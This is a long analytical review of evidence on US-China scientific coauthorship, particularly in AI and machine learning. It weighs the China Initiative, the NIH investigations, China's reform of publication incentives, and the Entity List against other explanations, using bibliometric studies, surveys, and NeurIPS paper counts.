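Publication lag can lead people to dismiss a policy effect too quickly. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026) studied the journal *PLOS ONE* and found that collaboration between authors from English-speaking and other countries peaked in 2019, a year after the China Initiative began. The study treats this as inconsistent with suppression by policy. But work on most papers published in 2019 began before the Initiative, so the peak is weak evidence against a policy effect. The study also suggests that since 2022, AI writing tools may have replaced coauthors who helped with the English. If so, collaboration should decline from 2023 onwards among first authors from many non-English-speaking countries, including ones that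 no security rule mentions.

Growth in China's research capacity should gradually lower the share of Chinese papers with foreign coauthors. The fall should appear with every partner country and in most fields, and be fastest where Chinese output grew fastest. This growth would not explain a sudden fall in the number of papers with one country. A larger supply of good Chinese researchers should also raise the share of American papers with a Chinese coauthor. If that share falls instead, while the equivalent European share keeps rising, growth in Chinese output is a poor explanation.

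Capacity and rules can also work together. A professor in Shanghai who has an excellent colleague down the corridor will give up a troublesome American partnership more readily than he would have in 2005. The rule that ended the partnership might have had little effect on him then, so there is no single correct way to divide the lost papers between the two causes.

China's reform of publication incentives is the alternative explanation that Western discussions most often leave out. In February 2020 the education and science ministries told universities to stop paying cash bonuses for papers in internationally indexed journals and to stop using counts of such papers as a direct basis for promotion. Evaluators were to look at a few representative works instead, and under the science ministry's rules at least a third of these should normally come from Chinese journals. If the reform caused a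 decline, papers with European, Japanese and American coauthors should all have fallen relative to trend from about 2021, along with domestic papers in the same foreign journals, and low-status journals should have lost the most. The share of papers with foreign coauthors could rise or fall. If domestic teams moved to Chinese-language journals that Scopus doesn't cover, a larger share of the papers left in the database would have foreign coauthors.

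The incentive reform should also have affected machine learning less than most fields, because the science ministry counted papers presented at top conferences, in China or abroad, among the high-quality work it wanted to reward. If US-China papers fell in low-ranking journals but not at NeurIPS and ICML, the reform is a plausible cause. It would be a much less plausible cause if US-China papers fell at the top conferences while China-Europe papers did not.

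## US-China coauthorship in machine learning since 2010

American and Chinese researchers wrote about four times as many AI papers together in 2021 as in 2010. Growth slowed or stopped around 2019. Since then, joint papers have made up a shrinking share of both countries' output, and in some databases their number has fallen too. At the NeurIPS conference, joint papers were about as common in 2025 as in 2024. Most of the long-term data cover AI as a whole, so they are only indirect evidence about machine learning.

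### A decade of growth

The most quoted figures come from the AI Index, an annual statistical report by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) supplies the data, merging several databases and using a classifier to pick out papers on AI. CSET counts a paper once for each pair of countries among its authors, so a paper by four Americans and four Chinese is one US-China collaboration. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) gives 10,470 such papers for 2021. The next largest pair, Britain and China, had 4,130. Joint US-China papers rose from roughly 1.3 to 2.1 percent of the world's yearly AI publications between 2010 and 2021, while the total grew from about 200,000 to 496,000.

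US-China coauthorship rose fourfold over 11 years, an average of about 13 percent a year. In 2021 it grew only 2.1 percent, the smallest rise in the series, and commentators have often cited this as a sign that politics was starting to affect collaboration.

The 2.1 percent rise is uncertain, because the previous year's edition of the same index showed a fall. Stanford HAI's *China and the United States* (2022) put the 2021 total at 9,660, slightly below a peak in 2019, and the South China Morning Post reported it as a drop from more than 10,000 in 2020. In the 2023 edition, the 2021 total was 810 papers higher and the fall had become a small rise. Raymond Perrault, who co-chairs the index's steering committee, had said in 2022 that the dip might reflect a lag in the data, a temporary disruption or something more fundamental. Late records probably account for much of the revision, but CSET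 also changed its method for the 2023 edition by adding a keyword search for Chinese-language papers. That change may explain why the reported growth since 2010 went from fivefold to fourfold between the two editions, since late records would hardly affect the 2010 count.

Both editions show that growth had stalled by 2021, but they differ on whether it had turned negative. The 2022 edition also showed small declines in coauthorship between most other countries, including the United States, Canada and European countries, so at least part of the stall was unrelated to China.

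For later years, the research chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) breaks publications down by country, sector and topic, but its contents list no series for pairs of countries such as the US and China.

### The peak in 2019

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million AI papers from Web of Science, published up to 2025. They divide the period since 2000 into four phases: a network centred on the West until 2009, China's rise from 2010 to 2016, peak collaboration from 2017 to 2021, and "strategic bifurcation" since 2022. Marina Zhang told The Wire China, a news magazine, that US-China partnership in AI peaked in 2019 and that the share of joint papers has been declining in recent years. She added that one cluster of countries is forming around China and another around the United States.

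The study attributes the split increasingly to political intervention. Network analysis can show when a split happened, but identifying the cause requires a comparison such as difference-in-differences. Two clusters can also form without any partnership ending, if ties within each cluster grow faster than ties between them.

ASPI, the Australian think tank, dates the peak to 2019 as well. Its tracker covers more than 7 million papers in 74 technologies that it considers critical. These include nanomaterials and other fields far from machine learning, so the result is only indirect evidence here. ASPI first adds up joint work, giving a paper less weight if people from other countries are also on it. It then divides this weighted total, $C_{AB}$, by the geometric mean of the two countries' research outputs, $R_A$ and $R_B$, to get what it calls collaboration intensity:

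$$I_{AB} = \frac{C_{AB}}{\sqrt{R_A \times R_B}}$$

Both the weighted total and the intensity have fallen since 2019, and ASPI adds that US-China intensity is drifting back to its 2005 level. At that level, Americans and Chinese would still do several times as much research together as they did in 2005, because the intensity formula adjusts for each country's output. The number of papers in the dataset grew fivefold between 2005 and 2024, and China's share of them rose from 13 to nearly 40 percent, so China's output grew about fifteenfold. Even if American output had not grown at all, joint work would have had to nearly quadruple to keep its intensity constant.

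ASPI reports that nearly half of China's international collaborations involved Americans in 2016 and slightly more than a quarter do now, but the number of collaborations with Americans may have fallen much less than the share. If the share fell from 48 to 27 percent while China's international work grew by 64 percent, as its international papers in all fields did between 2018 and 2025, collaboration with Americans would have fallen by only 8 percent. The rest of the drop in the share would come from growth with other partners. The tracker shows such growth. Saudi Arabia rose from 46th to 8th among China's most intensive partners between 2005 and 2024, and Italy has steadily done more with China since the early 2010s. But Britain's intensity with China levelled off from 2021.

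ASPI concludes that the policies of the late 2010s are having an effect, because the downturn coincided with them. The timing does fit, but it is the tracker's only evidence for the claim, and several other things happened at about the same time.

### A drift that began before the rules

Counts of joint US-China papers rose until about 2019, but measures that adjust for the size of the two countries had been falling for years. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) uses nearly 2 million AI papers from OpenAlex, published between 1990 and 2021, to identify which countries work together more than their overall level of collaboration would predict. In 2021 France wrote 198 AI papers with Italy and only 52 with Tunisia, but the tie with France matters more to Tunisia because it made up 15 percent of Tunisia's collaborations and 5 percent of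 Italy's.

To adjust for this, the study generated random versions of each year's collaboration network. On average, these keep each country's number of partners and total number of collaborations, but otherwise shuffle who works with whom. The study then calculated a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the real number of joint papers lies above or below the random average. The US-China score has been falling since the 2000s, moving further below the random average even though the number of joint papers grew every decade.

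A z-score measures how surprising a gap is and does not translate directly into a number of missing papers. The gap's start date is more useful. In the 2000s, no American prosecutor was looking for undisclosed Chinese grants, and the government was not yet warning universities about Chinese partners as it does now. Wu and colleagues found a later start for science as a whole, 2015, but that also predates the China Initiative.

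Gallo and colleagues found that the countries with the most AI papers are mostly drifting apart from one another, including countries that are not rivals. Within the European Union, the largest producers are drifting apart while moving closer to smaller members, even though no research security rule restricts collaboration between Germany and France, for example. One plausible mechanism is that large research systems keep gaining partners in countries that used to publish little, so each old partner accounts for a smaller share of their collaborations. The US-China decline could be a strong case of the same process, possibly with a political component as well. Data that end in 2021 would capture only the beginning of any political effect.

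Growth in team size makes all of these trends harder to interpret. The average AI paper had 2.1 authors in 1990 and 4.2 in 2021, according to Zhou and colleagues. A larger team is more likely to include someone abroad, so the share of papers with foreign coauthors can rise even if individual researchers don't become more inclined to work across borders.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, tried a measure that goes below the level of the paper. For a paper with $n$ authors, of whom $m$ pairs are in different countries, it is

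$$\frac{m}{n(n-1)/2}$$

or the fraction of all possible pairs of authors that cross a border. With three Americans and one Chinese author, three of the six pairs do, which gives 0.5. If the American professor adds six of her own students, nine of 45 pairs do, and the result drops to 0.2, though nobody has lost a foreign colleague. This measure therefore errs in the opposite direction from the share of papers.

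In most of the five subfields the study compared, the fraction of cross-border pairs peaked between 2010 and 2014 and then fell. Li and colleagues suspect the main reason is the recent decline in exchanges between China and the United States, but that decline came too late to have started the fall. Growing teams are a simpler explanation for at least the first part of it.

### The main machine learning conferences

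The same study is one of the few that separate machine learning from the rest of AI. It covers 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and mid-2024, with NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR grouped as machine learning. Between 2020 and 2024, the US-China pair made up about 12.4 percent of international collaboration across all five subfields, more than any other pair. Its share was about 15 percent in web research and information retrieval but about 8 percent in machine learning, where Britain and Germany ranked higher. The share of machine learning papers with any international collaboration fell sharply in those years, to well below the level in the other subfields. Worsening US-China relations may be partly responsible, though this is the study's speculation.

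The fall in international collaboration may instead reflect missing data. The study takes its affiliations from OpenAlex, whose gaps would hide collaborations with industry as well as international ones. For example, the study's table of highly cited work lists no institution for the paper that introduced PyTorch, perhaps the field's most widely used software library. Such gaps should lower the international and industry shares together, and both did fall. The share of machine learning papers involving industry dropped to 11.4 percent in 2020–2024, which is odd because companies were hiring much of the field in those years. The study's explanation is that companies moved their joint work to other topics and built their own research teams, but missing affiliations would produce the same pattern even if no one's behaviour had changed.

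The 8 percent figure is more reliable because it is a share of the international collaborations that the study identified. Missing affiliations would distort it only if they were more common for some countries than for others. But the figure covers a single period, 2020–2024, so its low level is not evidence of a decline. Machine learning conferences may always have had a weaker Chinese presence than computer vision conferences. No Chinese company is among the 15 that collaborated most on the machine learning papers, while SenseTime is in the top five for vision.

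A direct count from one conference avoids some of these problems. An analysis published by the technology magazine WIRED in January 2026 found that 141 of 5,290 papers at NeurIPS 2025 had authors at both American and Chinese institutions, compared with 134 of 4,497 the year before. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) rounded the 2025 result to 3 percent. KrASIA also gives 5,290 as the number of accepted papers in 2025, out of 21,575 submissions.

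The joint share was 2.98 percent in 2024 and 2.67 percent in 2025, a fall of 0.31 percentage points. Some difference between two years is inevitable, because a few papers more or less will make it through review. If each paper is treated as an independent draw, the standard error of the difference, with $p$ for the joint share and $n$ for the number of papers in each year, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_{24}(1-p_{24})}{n_{24}} + \frac{p_{25}(1-p_{25})}{n_{25}}} \approx 0.34 \text{ percentage points}$$

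The fall is slightly less than one standard error. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time, so WIRED's count shows no detectable change.

The comparison doesn't rule out a change in the number of joint papers. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a tenth, and the real uncertainty is somewhat larger because papers from the same laboratory are not independent of each other. With around 140 joint papers a year, the comparison would probably not detect the effect of a rule that eliminated a fifth of them.

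The NeurIPS figures also cover only 2024 and 2025, and they would look the same if joint work had halved between 2018 and 2023 and then levelled off. NeurIPS posts its papers online, so running the same count for every year back to 2015 would show whether that happened. The 2026 figures will be harder to interpret because a dispute over sanctions that March led Chinese professional bodies to call for a boycott of the conference.

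Some researchers have the impression that joint work has almost disappeared. Mengye Ren of New York University, who was communications chair of NeurIPS 2025, told The Wire China that he had seen "very few, if any" US-China collaborations. His impression is compatible with WIRED's count. If 2.7 percent of papers are joint, someone who reads 25 papers at random has an about even chance of finding none.

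The share of joint papers is also low given how much the two countries publish. If each had authors on a third of the papers and researchers chose coauthors regardless of country, about 11 percent of papers would be joint. Some shortfall is normal, and the NeurIPS figures alone can't show whether this shortfall has grown.

### Why the sources differ

The sources seem to contradict each other more than they do. They cover different papers and years, and most of them measure different things.

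| Source | Papers covered | Years | Measure | US-China result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, 2023 edition | AI publications of all kinds | 2010–2021 | Number | Fourfold rise, then a stall |
| Gallo and colleagues | 2.0 million AI papers | 2000–2021 | Number relative to a random network | Falling since the 2000s |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.4 million AI papers | 2000–2025 | Network of joint papers | Peak in 2019 |
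| ASPI | 7 million papers in 74 technologies | 2005–2024 | Weighted number and intensity | Peak in 2019 |
| Li and colleagues | 23,135 machine learning conference papers | 2020–2024 for this result | Share of international collaboration | About 8 percent |
| WIRED | 9,787 NeurIPS papers | 2024–2025 | Share of papers | No detectable change |

Counts of AI publications depend heavily on how AI is defined. The AI Index counted 496,000 publications in 2021. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) reports that Digital Science, a research technology company, counted 60,000 in 2024, about an eighth as many. A broad definition includes a lot of work that applies standard methods to other subjects. CSET labelled only about 43,000 of the AI Index's 2021 publications as machine learning, plus 59,000 as pattern recognition.

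The mix of venues also matters. Journal articles made up 60 percent of the index's publications in 2021, and conference papers only 17 percent. The number of conference papers in the index had fallen by a fifth since 2019, while journal articles grew by 15 percent in 2021 alone. But Li and colleagues found that the number of papers at the leading conferences kept growing through the pandemic. So the decline must reflect either fewer papers at smaller meetings or records that arrived late. Either could have slowed the growth in joint papers for 2021 without any change at NeurIPS or ICML.

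Ellis reports that in 2024 China was the top AI collaborator of the United States, Britain and the European Union. This is compatible with a 2019 peak in US-China coauthorship, because a partner can stay in first place while collaborating less. China's first place is unsurprising, since it produced as many AI papers in 2024 as the other three combined.

The most serious limitation for judging the effect of the rules is the range of years the data cover. The AI Index series and the data from Gallo et al. and Zhou et al. all stop at 2021, the year before the China Initiative ended and well before the newer grant conditions. Among the sources in the table that run past 2021, only the two conference studies cover machine learning separately, and neither provides a yearly series of US-China papers that includes the years before and after 2018.

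### Safety research and citation impact

AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, is a small field in which both governments might see a reason to cooperate. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked at where the foreign coauthors of American safety researchers work. China overtook Britain as the most common location in 2017 and stayed first through 2022, the last year with complete data, even though the China Initiative covered most of that period. As with AI in general, China could have stayed first while joint work declined, and in a small field a few productive laboratories can determine the ranking. A large majority of the American safety papers had no foreign coauthor, so even a complete end to joint work with China would have left most of the field's output in place.

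Whether fewer joint papers would be a loss to science depends partly on how good they are. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli et al., 2024), the best-known study, measures impact by citations. Some of the advantage it finds for joint papers may arise because laboratories with partners abroad are often strong to begin with, and because a paper with authors in two countries has two professional networks to cite it. The study also covers a period when Chinese teams were weaker than they are now. China accounted for 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021, according to Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index. The benefit of having an American partner may therefore have shrunk since the period studied, or the benefit of having a Chinese partner may have grown.

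### What an explanation has to fit

The relative decline began before 2018. Research security rules may have steepened it, but they can't have started it.

The rules are a more plausible explanation for the peak in the number of joint papers. Joint AI papers grew quickly for most of the 2010s and then stalled around 2019, shortly after the China Initiative began. The pandemic is an alternative explanation for the years immediately after the peak, especially since the 2022 AI Index showed dips in collaboration between most other countries too. But it doesn't explain why US-China work in ASPI's critical technologies had not recovered by 2024.

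Zhou and colleagues found that the share of American AI papers with Chinese coauthors rose up to 2021. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear drove American researchers in general away from Chinese partners. Fear could still have slowed the rise or deterred only some researchers.

Most of the partnership survived. China was still the leading foreign partner of American AI researchers in 2024, after six years of prosecutions, blacklists and visa refusals, and the joint share of papers at NeurIPS did not collapse in 2025. If the rules had an effect, they prevented some joint papers while many others continued to appear, and national totals are poorly suited to identifying whose papers were lost.

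## Effects of the China Initiative and the NIH investigations

Several economists have tracked individual researchers before and after 2018 to see who lost collaborations. In the two most detailed studies, researchers with US-China ties did worse after 2018 than researchers with other foreign ties, and citations to their papers fell by 6 to 10 percent. The estimates for coauthorship also suggest a decline, but they are less certain, and none of them isolates machine learning.

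### American scientists with Chinese coauthors

The NIH investigations began on August 20, 2018, when the agency's director wrote to universities about undisclosed foreign support. By July 2021 NIH had reported cases involving 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and 90 percent of them had links to China. *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) measured how the output of American life scientists changed in these years.

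The study used PubMed, an index of biomedical research, to identify principal investigators, the scientists who lead a project or laboratory. Of these, 35,140 had written at least one paper with someone in China between 2010 and 2014. The comparison group was 78,086 scientists who had foreign coauthors in the same years but none in China up to 2018. The study then compared how the two groups' output changed between 2015–2018 and 2019–2021.

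Relative to the comparison group, scientists with Chinese coauthors published about 2 percent fewer PubMed papers after 2018, and citations to their PubMed papers fell by about 10 percent. Stanford SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?* summarises an earlier version of the study, which estimated declines of 1.9 and 7.1 percent. With one more year of data, the estimate for papers barely changed, but the estimated fall in citations grew considerably. Citations could fall without the science getting worse, because a paper without a Chinese coauthor has fewer Chinese readers who know one of its authors.

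Before 2019, scientists with Chinese coauthors published 5.9 PubMed papers a year, against 3.0 in the comparison group. The selection rules produce part of this gap, because they always place a prolific scientist with partners in both Germany and China in the first group. When Jia and colleagues reweighted the comparison group to match the first group's earlier output, the estimates barely changed. They also found no sign that the groups were diverging before 2019. The effect was already present in 2019, so the pandemic can't have started it.

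Even if all 214 investigated scientists had been in the sample, they would have made up 0.6 percent of the scientists with Chinese coauthors, too few to produce a fall of this size on their own. Scientists at universities with publicly reported investigations did no worse than those elsewhere. These findings are consistent with a chilling effect, and the study's 12 interviews support that reading. Most of the scientists interviewed were reluctant to start or continue work with Chinese institutions. Some said they could lawfully have continued, but that any mistake in their reporting might bring intense scrutiny. The few who felt largely unaffected were not of Chinese heritage.

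Differences between fields help a little to separate the effects of the NIH investigations from those of the China Initiative, which began less than three months later. Citations fell more in fields where NIH funded more of the research, which suggests that the agency's investigations mattered. They also fell more in fields with more US-China papers, and this relationship was stronger.

The study reports a 5.8 percent fall in joint papers with China. This figure bears most directly on who works with whom, but it is also the hardest to trust. Scientists entered the comparison group only if they had written no papers with co-authors in China up to 2018, so that group's count starts at zero and can only rise. The other group qualified through such papers from 2010 to 2014, and some of those partnerships would have ended anyway, so the method could have shown a fall even without any investigations.

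The percentage is also hard to interpret, because the study uses the logarithm of one plus the number of papers. For a scientist who wrote one joint paper a year, a fall of 0.058 on that scale means about 11 percent fewer joint papers.

The same study includes a simpler comparison, covering all American PubMed papers. Growth in the share with Chinese coauthors slowed in 2019 and the share then declined, in contrast to collaboration with other countries. This comparison has no controls, but it avoids the selection problem because it doesn't depend on who was in which group.

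### Chinese scientists with American coauthors

Aghion and colleagues give the better estimate for coauthorship because they compare researchers in China who had relied on Americans with those who had relied on Europeans, and treat both groups symmetrically. The table shows their main results per researcher per year, with percentages calculated from levels before the shock.

| Outcome | Level before | Estimated effect | Change | p-value of earlier-trend test |
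|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with US coauthors | 0.254 | −0.020 | −8% | 0.57 |
| Citations to those papers | 8.3 | −1.1 | −14% | 0.07 |
| All papers | 3.06 | −0.07 | −2% | 0.97 |
| Papers in top journals | 0.179 | −0.016 | −9% | 0.38 |
| All citations | 63.6 | −3.9 | −6% | 0.006 |
| Average h-index of coauthors | 14.9 | −0.4 | −3% | 0.15 |

In the first two rows, each paper counts as the share of its coauthors who were American, so a paper with one American among four coauthors counts as a quarter of a paper. The h-index measures a scientist's citation record. The last column gives the result of a test of whether the groups were moving in parallel before the shock, and a low value suggests that they were not.

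The 8 percent fall in joint papers is modest, at 0.02 papers per researcher per year, or about 470 a year across the whole group. The groups had previously moved in parallel on this measure, which makes the estimate one of the more credible in the literature. The fall was about 4 percent when the study included anyone with at least one American coauthor, instead of only those who relied heavily on Americans. A smaller effect makes sense because the broader group depended less on American coauthors on average.

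The study's headline figure of a 6 percent fall in citations fails the test of earlier trends. The finding still has support, because dividing each researcher's citations by the average for papers of the same year gives a fall of about 5 percent, and that version passes. The evidence for a fall in top-journal papers is weaker. With Scopus's own journal ranking in place of the study's, the fall shrinks to 2 percent and is no longer statistically significant.

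The measures reduced new partnerships most. Before they began, about 24 percent of these researchers published with a new American coauthor in a typical year, and the measures lowered this share by about 2 percentage points. Publishing with an American partner of more than five years became slightly more common, although the groups had already been diverging on that outcome. The American scientists interviewed by Jia and colleagues likewise described a particular reluctance to start new projects.

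Joint work with Americans also fell more among stronger researchers, as measured by their earlier citations. It hardly changed for the least-cited third of the sample, but fell by about 17 percent in the middle third and 22 percent in the top third. The average of these three estimates is roughly twice the overall figure, so their order is more reliable than their exact sizes.

Some of the lost coauthorship might only reflect a change in how researchers list their affiliations. Aghion and colleagues reran the analysis without researchers who also had an American affiliation and still found a fall in output and citations. But for joint papers, the groups compared in this smaller sample were already following different trends beforehand (p = 0.038), so we can't tell from this check how many collaborations actually ended.

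The total loss of papers was 3.7 times the direct loss of American coauthorship, 0.074 papers a year compared with 0.020. One explanation is that some papers could not be written without the American coauthor. If a paper with one American among four coauthors is never written, the direct loss is a quarter of a paper and the total loss is a whole one. The multiplier is very uncertain because the 95 percent confidence interval for the total loss runs from almost nothing to about 0.145 papers a year, or seven times the direct estimate.

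Aghion and colleagues use this multiplier to make a rough estimate of China's overall loss of papers. Americans' share of the authorship of Chinese papers fell from 3.5 percent in 2017 to 2.4 percent in 2021. Multiplying that 1.1-point fall by 3.7 gives a loss of about 4 percent of all Chinese papers. The calculation assumes that the 2018 restrictions caused the entire fall, which is doubtful because Chinese and American researchers' preference for working with each other had been weakening since 2015.

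A similar study by Li and Wang (2024) found a considerably smaller effect on Chinese researchers, and Aghion and colleagues explain why its method might hide one. Li and Wang matched the two groups on their output in the years just before the shock. Suppose that researchers with American ties always publish one paper a year, that the others publish one in half of all years, and that the restrictions do nothing. Matching selects the members of the second group who happened to publish every year beforehand. Afterwards they return to their usual half a paper, while the first group stays at one:

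$$(1 - 1) - (0.5 - 1) = +0.5$$

The estimated effect of the restrictions is then half a paper a year too high, so a real loss of that size would appear as no effect. The example is extreme, but an error in this direction is consistent with the gap between the two studies' results.

### Where the lost collaboration went

*The Displacement Effects of US-China Political Tensions* (Geng, Wu and Chen, 2025) examines coauthorship between countries instead of individual output. Its difference-in-differences analysis of the 29 most innovative countries from 2016 to 2022 found that US-China collaboration fell significantly after the China Initiative began. China's collaboration with some other advanced economies also fell, while collaboration within China and with non-western countries grew rapidly.

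If those losses extended to Europe, the estimate by Aghion and colleagues is too small, but probably not by much, because Europeans' share of the authorship of Chinese papers was 2.4 percent in both 2017 and 2021.

Domestic work in China was growing rapidly anyway, so its growth is weak evidence of displacement. The data on individuals also give little sign that the affected researchers switched to Chinese partners. Aghion and colleagues found that these researchers published about 2 percent fewer papers with Chinese coauthors than expected, and slightly fewer with partners outside China, the United States and Europe. They were just as likely as before to find a new coauthor. Some of the new coauthors may have been Europeans, but the study couldn't test this because its comparison group already worked with Europeans.

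Jia and colleagues found that the affected scientists in the United States wrote about 1 percent more papers with only American authors and no more with other foreign partners. So most of the domestic growth in China probably came from researchers who had no American partner to replace, including younger ones who chose local colleagues from the start.

Geng and colleagues also found clear effects in medicine and health, fields they describe as having no clear link to national security. NIH was investigating those fields, which makes the finding less surprising.

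### Fear among scientists of Chinese descent

Surveys offer more direct evidence of a chilling effect than publication counts do. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. Of the respondents, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 65 percent worried about collaborating with China, and 42 percent were afraid to conduct research. Yet 89 percent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

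The respondents were volunteers because no national list of such scientists exists from which to draw a random sample. The survey was also run for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group that formed in response to the prosecution of Gang Chen. People upset by the programme had more reason to reply. Xie and colleagues warn that the selection of respondents and their wish to give the expected answer would both exaggerate the harm.

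The survey relied on volunteers and had no comparison group, but it shows that several hundred scientists at American universities were worried about working with China, though not what other scientists thought. When asked why they felt unsafe, 67 percent cited government investigations of Chinese-origin researchers and 65 percent cited anti-Asian hate and violence. Closing the China Initiative would not address the hate and violence.

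Measuring how much worry the China Initiative created would require answers from the same people before 2018, or from similar scientists whom the investigations did not threaten. Economania's *Science under strain* (2025) offers a comparison of the second kind. More than half of Chinese-origin scientists in the United States said that concerns about government surveillance influenced their research decisions, compared with 12 percent of their non-Chinese peers. But part of this gap of about 40 percentage points may have existed before 2018.

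Worried scientists do not necessarily drop their coauthors. A 2021 survey by Lee and Li, which Aghion and colleagues cite, asked 1,949 scientists at leading American universities about their actual decisions. Among those who had done research involving China in the previous three years, 16 percent had ended or suspended a collaboration early or unexpectedly. The most common reason, given by 61 percent, was a wish to keep their distance from Chinese collaborators because of the China Initiative. If the 61 percent refers to those who had ended or suspended a collaboration, roughly one in ten of the scientists with Chinese research ties did so for this reason. That is far below the share who told Xie and colleagues they were worried, and close to the 8 percent fall in joint papers on the Chinese side.

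### Does the timing fit?

Aghion and colleagues argue that the restrictions could have had an effect as early as 2019, even though biomedical projects often take years, because they could have stopped papers that were nearly finished. Peer review outside the social sciences takes about 22 weeks on average, and most researchers in their sample publish at least once a year, with several projects under way at once. An earlier cause may also have contributed, since Economania's summary of research on the same tensions reports effects that appeared before the China Initiative's launch. If so, a study that measures effects from the end of 2018 is partly measuring the general worsening of relations.

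The 2019 peak in *PLOS ONE* collaboration is weak counter-evidence, both because of publication lag and because the data in *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* begin in 2019. Collaboration could have been higher in 2017.

The study's measure also covers much more than US-China work. It is the share of papers with at least one coauthor based in the United States, Britain, Ireland, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, among papers whose first author worked outside the main English-speaking countries. A paper with a first author in Brazil and a coauthor in Canada counts, for example. The share fell from 17.8 percent in 2019 to 12.2 percent in 2025. It dipped in 2020 and 2021, partly recovered in 2022 and fell sharply from 2023.

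The first dip and recovery are consistent with the pandemic. The later fall occurred among first authors in Asia, Europe, Africa and Latin America, so an American programme aimed at China can't be the main cause. The series has no year before 2019 for comparison, so it can't rule out an effect of the China Initiative in that year. The years after 2022 are harder to interpret because something unrelated to China was reducing collaboration with English-speaking countries in general.

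### Carrying the estimates over to machine learning

None of these studies provides a usable number for machine learning. Aghion and colleagues estimate effects separately for 16 fields, including computer science, but they present the results in charts without a table of values. They identify materials science, energy, pharmacology and chemical engineering as the hardest-hit fields. The charts cover total papers, top-journal papers and citations, so even an exact value for computer science would not measure lost coauthorship. A separate analysis, broken down by the American coauthor's role, excludes computer science on the grounds that its papers often list authors alphabetically.

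The field patterns in Jia and colleagues support opposite expectations for machine learning. Citations fell more in fields where US-China papers were common, and information and computing sciences rank fairly high on that measure. In the study's data, US-China papers made up 9.2 percent of papers in that field, compared with 6.4 percent in biochemistry and cell biology. But citations also fell more in fields where NIH funded the research. NSF is the main funder of academic computer science, so a machine learning professor with no biomedical projects had little reason to fear a letter from NIH.

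Aghion and colleagues found larger losses in fields where papers with American authors had received a larger share of citations, presumably because good replacements for American partners were scarce. This finding is also hard to apply to machine learning, because they measured citation shares with papers from 2000 to 2012, before Chinese machine learning had caught up. The measure therefore probably overstates how hard American partners were to replace by 2019.

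The best evidence of a chilling effect in machine learning comes from a survey by Xie and colleagues. Engineering and computer science faculty were among the groups most likely to fear conducting research, and were much more likely than others to consider avoiding federal grants. The difference over grants disappeared once the analysis accounted for fear. The survey combines the two disciplines, though, so its results may not hold for machine learning researchers, whose worries differ from those of engineers in areas such as jet turbines.

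Migration could hide some of the lost collaboration. Xie and colleagues found that returns to China among engineers and computer scientists had been rising well before 2018 and rose faster afterwards. Song-Chun Zhu, for example, left UCLA, where he ran a computer vision centre, and now heads an AI institute at Peking University. If a scientist who moves keeps writing papers with former US colleagues, work that used to be purely American becomes a US-China collaboration. The number of joint papers can then hold steady even as other partnerships end.

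If the 8 percent loss applied to machine learning, NeurIPS would have had about 12 fewer US-China papers in 2025, a difference too small to detect in a single year. The lack of a visible collapse at NeurIPS is therefore consistent with the effects found in other fields, though it is evidence against a much larger effect.

Zhou and colleagues found that the share of American AI papers with Chinese coauthors rose up to 2021. This suggests a smaller effect in AI than in biomedicine, but the studies so far can't distinguish a small effect from none.

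### After the programme ended

The data in the main causal studies end too early to test whether the effects faded. Jia and colleagues and Aghion and colleagues use data up to 2021, and Geng and colleagues use data up to 2022, the year the Justice Department closed the China Initiative. Up to 2021, the loss of citations among Chinese researchers was, if anything, growing.

Later figures show no rebound. The share of China's papers with foreign coauthors fell from 27.4 percent in 2018 to 20 percent in 2023, according to Clarivate data reported by Times Higher Education. The growth of domestic research could explain that fall by itself. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.-China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* is more relevant because it covers US-China coauthorship specifically. It reports a recent drop of about 20 percent and predicts further decline.

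A continued decline after the China Initiative closed doesn't prove that the programme had a lasting effect, because funding agencies went on investigating researchers, disclosure rules became stricter, and new measures followed. The programme's effect on new partnerships would also take time to show fully. For example, a professor and a student who never made contact in 2019 might otherwise have written papers together both that year and in 2024.

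## Effects of blacklisting universities and companies

Blacklists name particular institutions, so researchers can compare a listed institution with a similar unlisted one. Economists have done this several times for Chinese companies, mostly using patent data. There is much less evidence on universities, which matter more to academic machine learning.

### Seven universities with defence ties

*The impact of Economic Sanctions towards China-US Scientific Collaboration* (Lu and Xiao, 2025) studied the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of large Chinese engineering universities with close ties to the arms industry. The group includes Beihang University in Beijing and the Harbin Institute of Technology. All seven were on the US Commerce Department's Entity List by the end of 2020. Lu and Xiao collected 361,573 of the universities' publications from Web of Science journal indexes, dropped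 the single-author papers, and sorted the rest by who led the work and where the partners were.

The number of papers with American institutions grew until 2019 and then declined, whether a Chinese or an American institution led them. The number of papers with other Chinese institutions kept growing until 2023, as did the number with partners in other countries, such as France and Russia.

This contrast indicates that something after 2019 affected American partners in particular. The pandemic, China's growing research capacity and its 2020 reform of publication incentives are less likely to be the main cause, because each should have held back papers with French coauthors too.

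US-China work in critical technologies peaked in 2019 for China as a whole, including unlisted universities, so any later decline at these seven universities may not be specific to them. Lu and Xiao did not compare the seven with unlisted universities, and they acknowledge that they have not yet estimated a causal effect.

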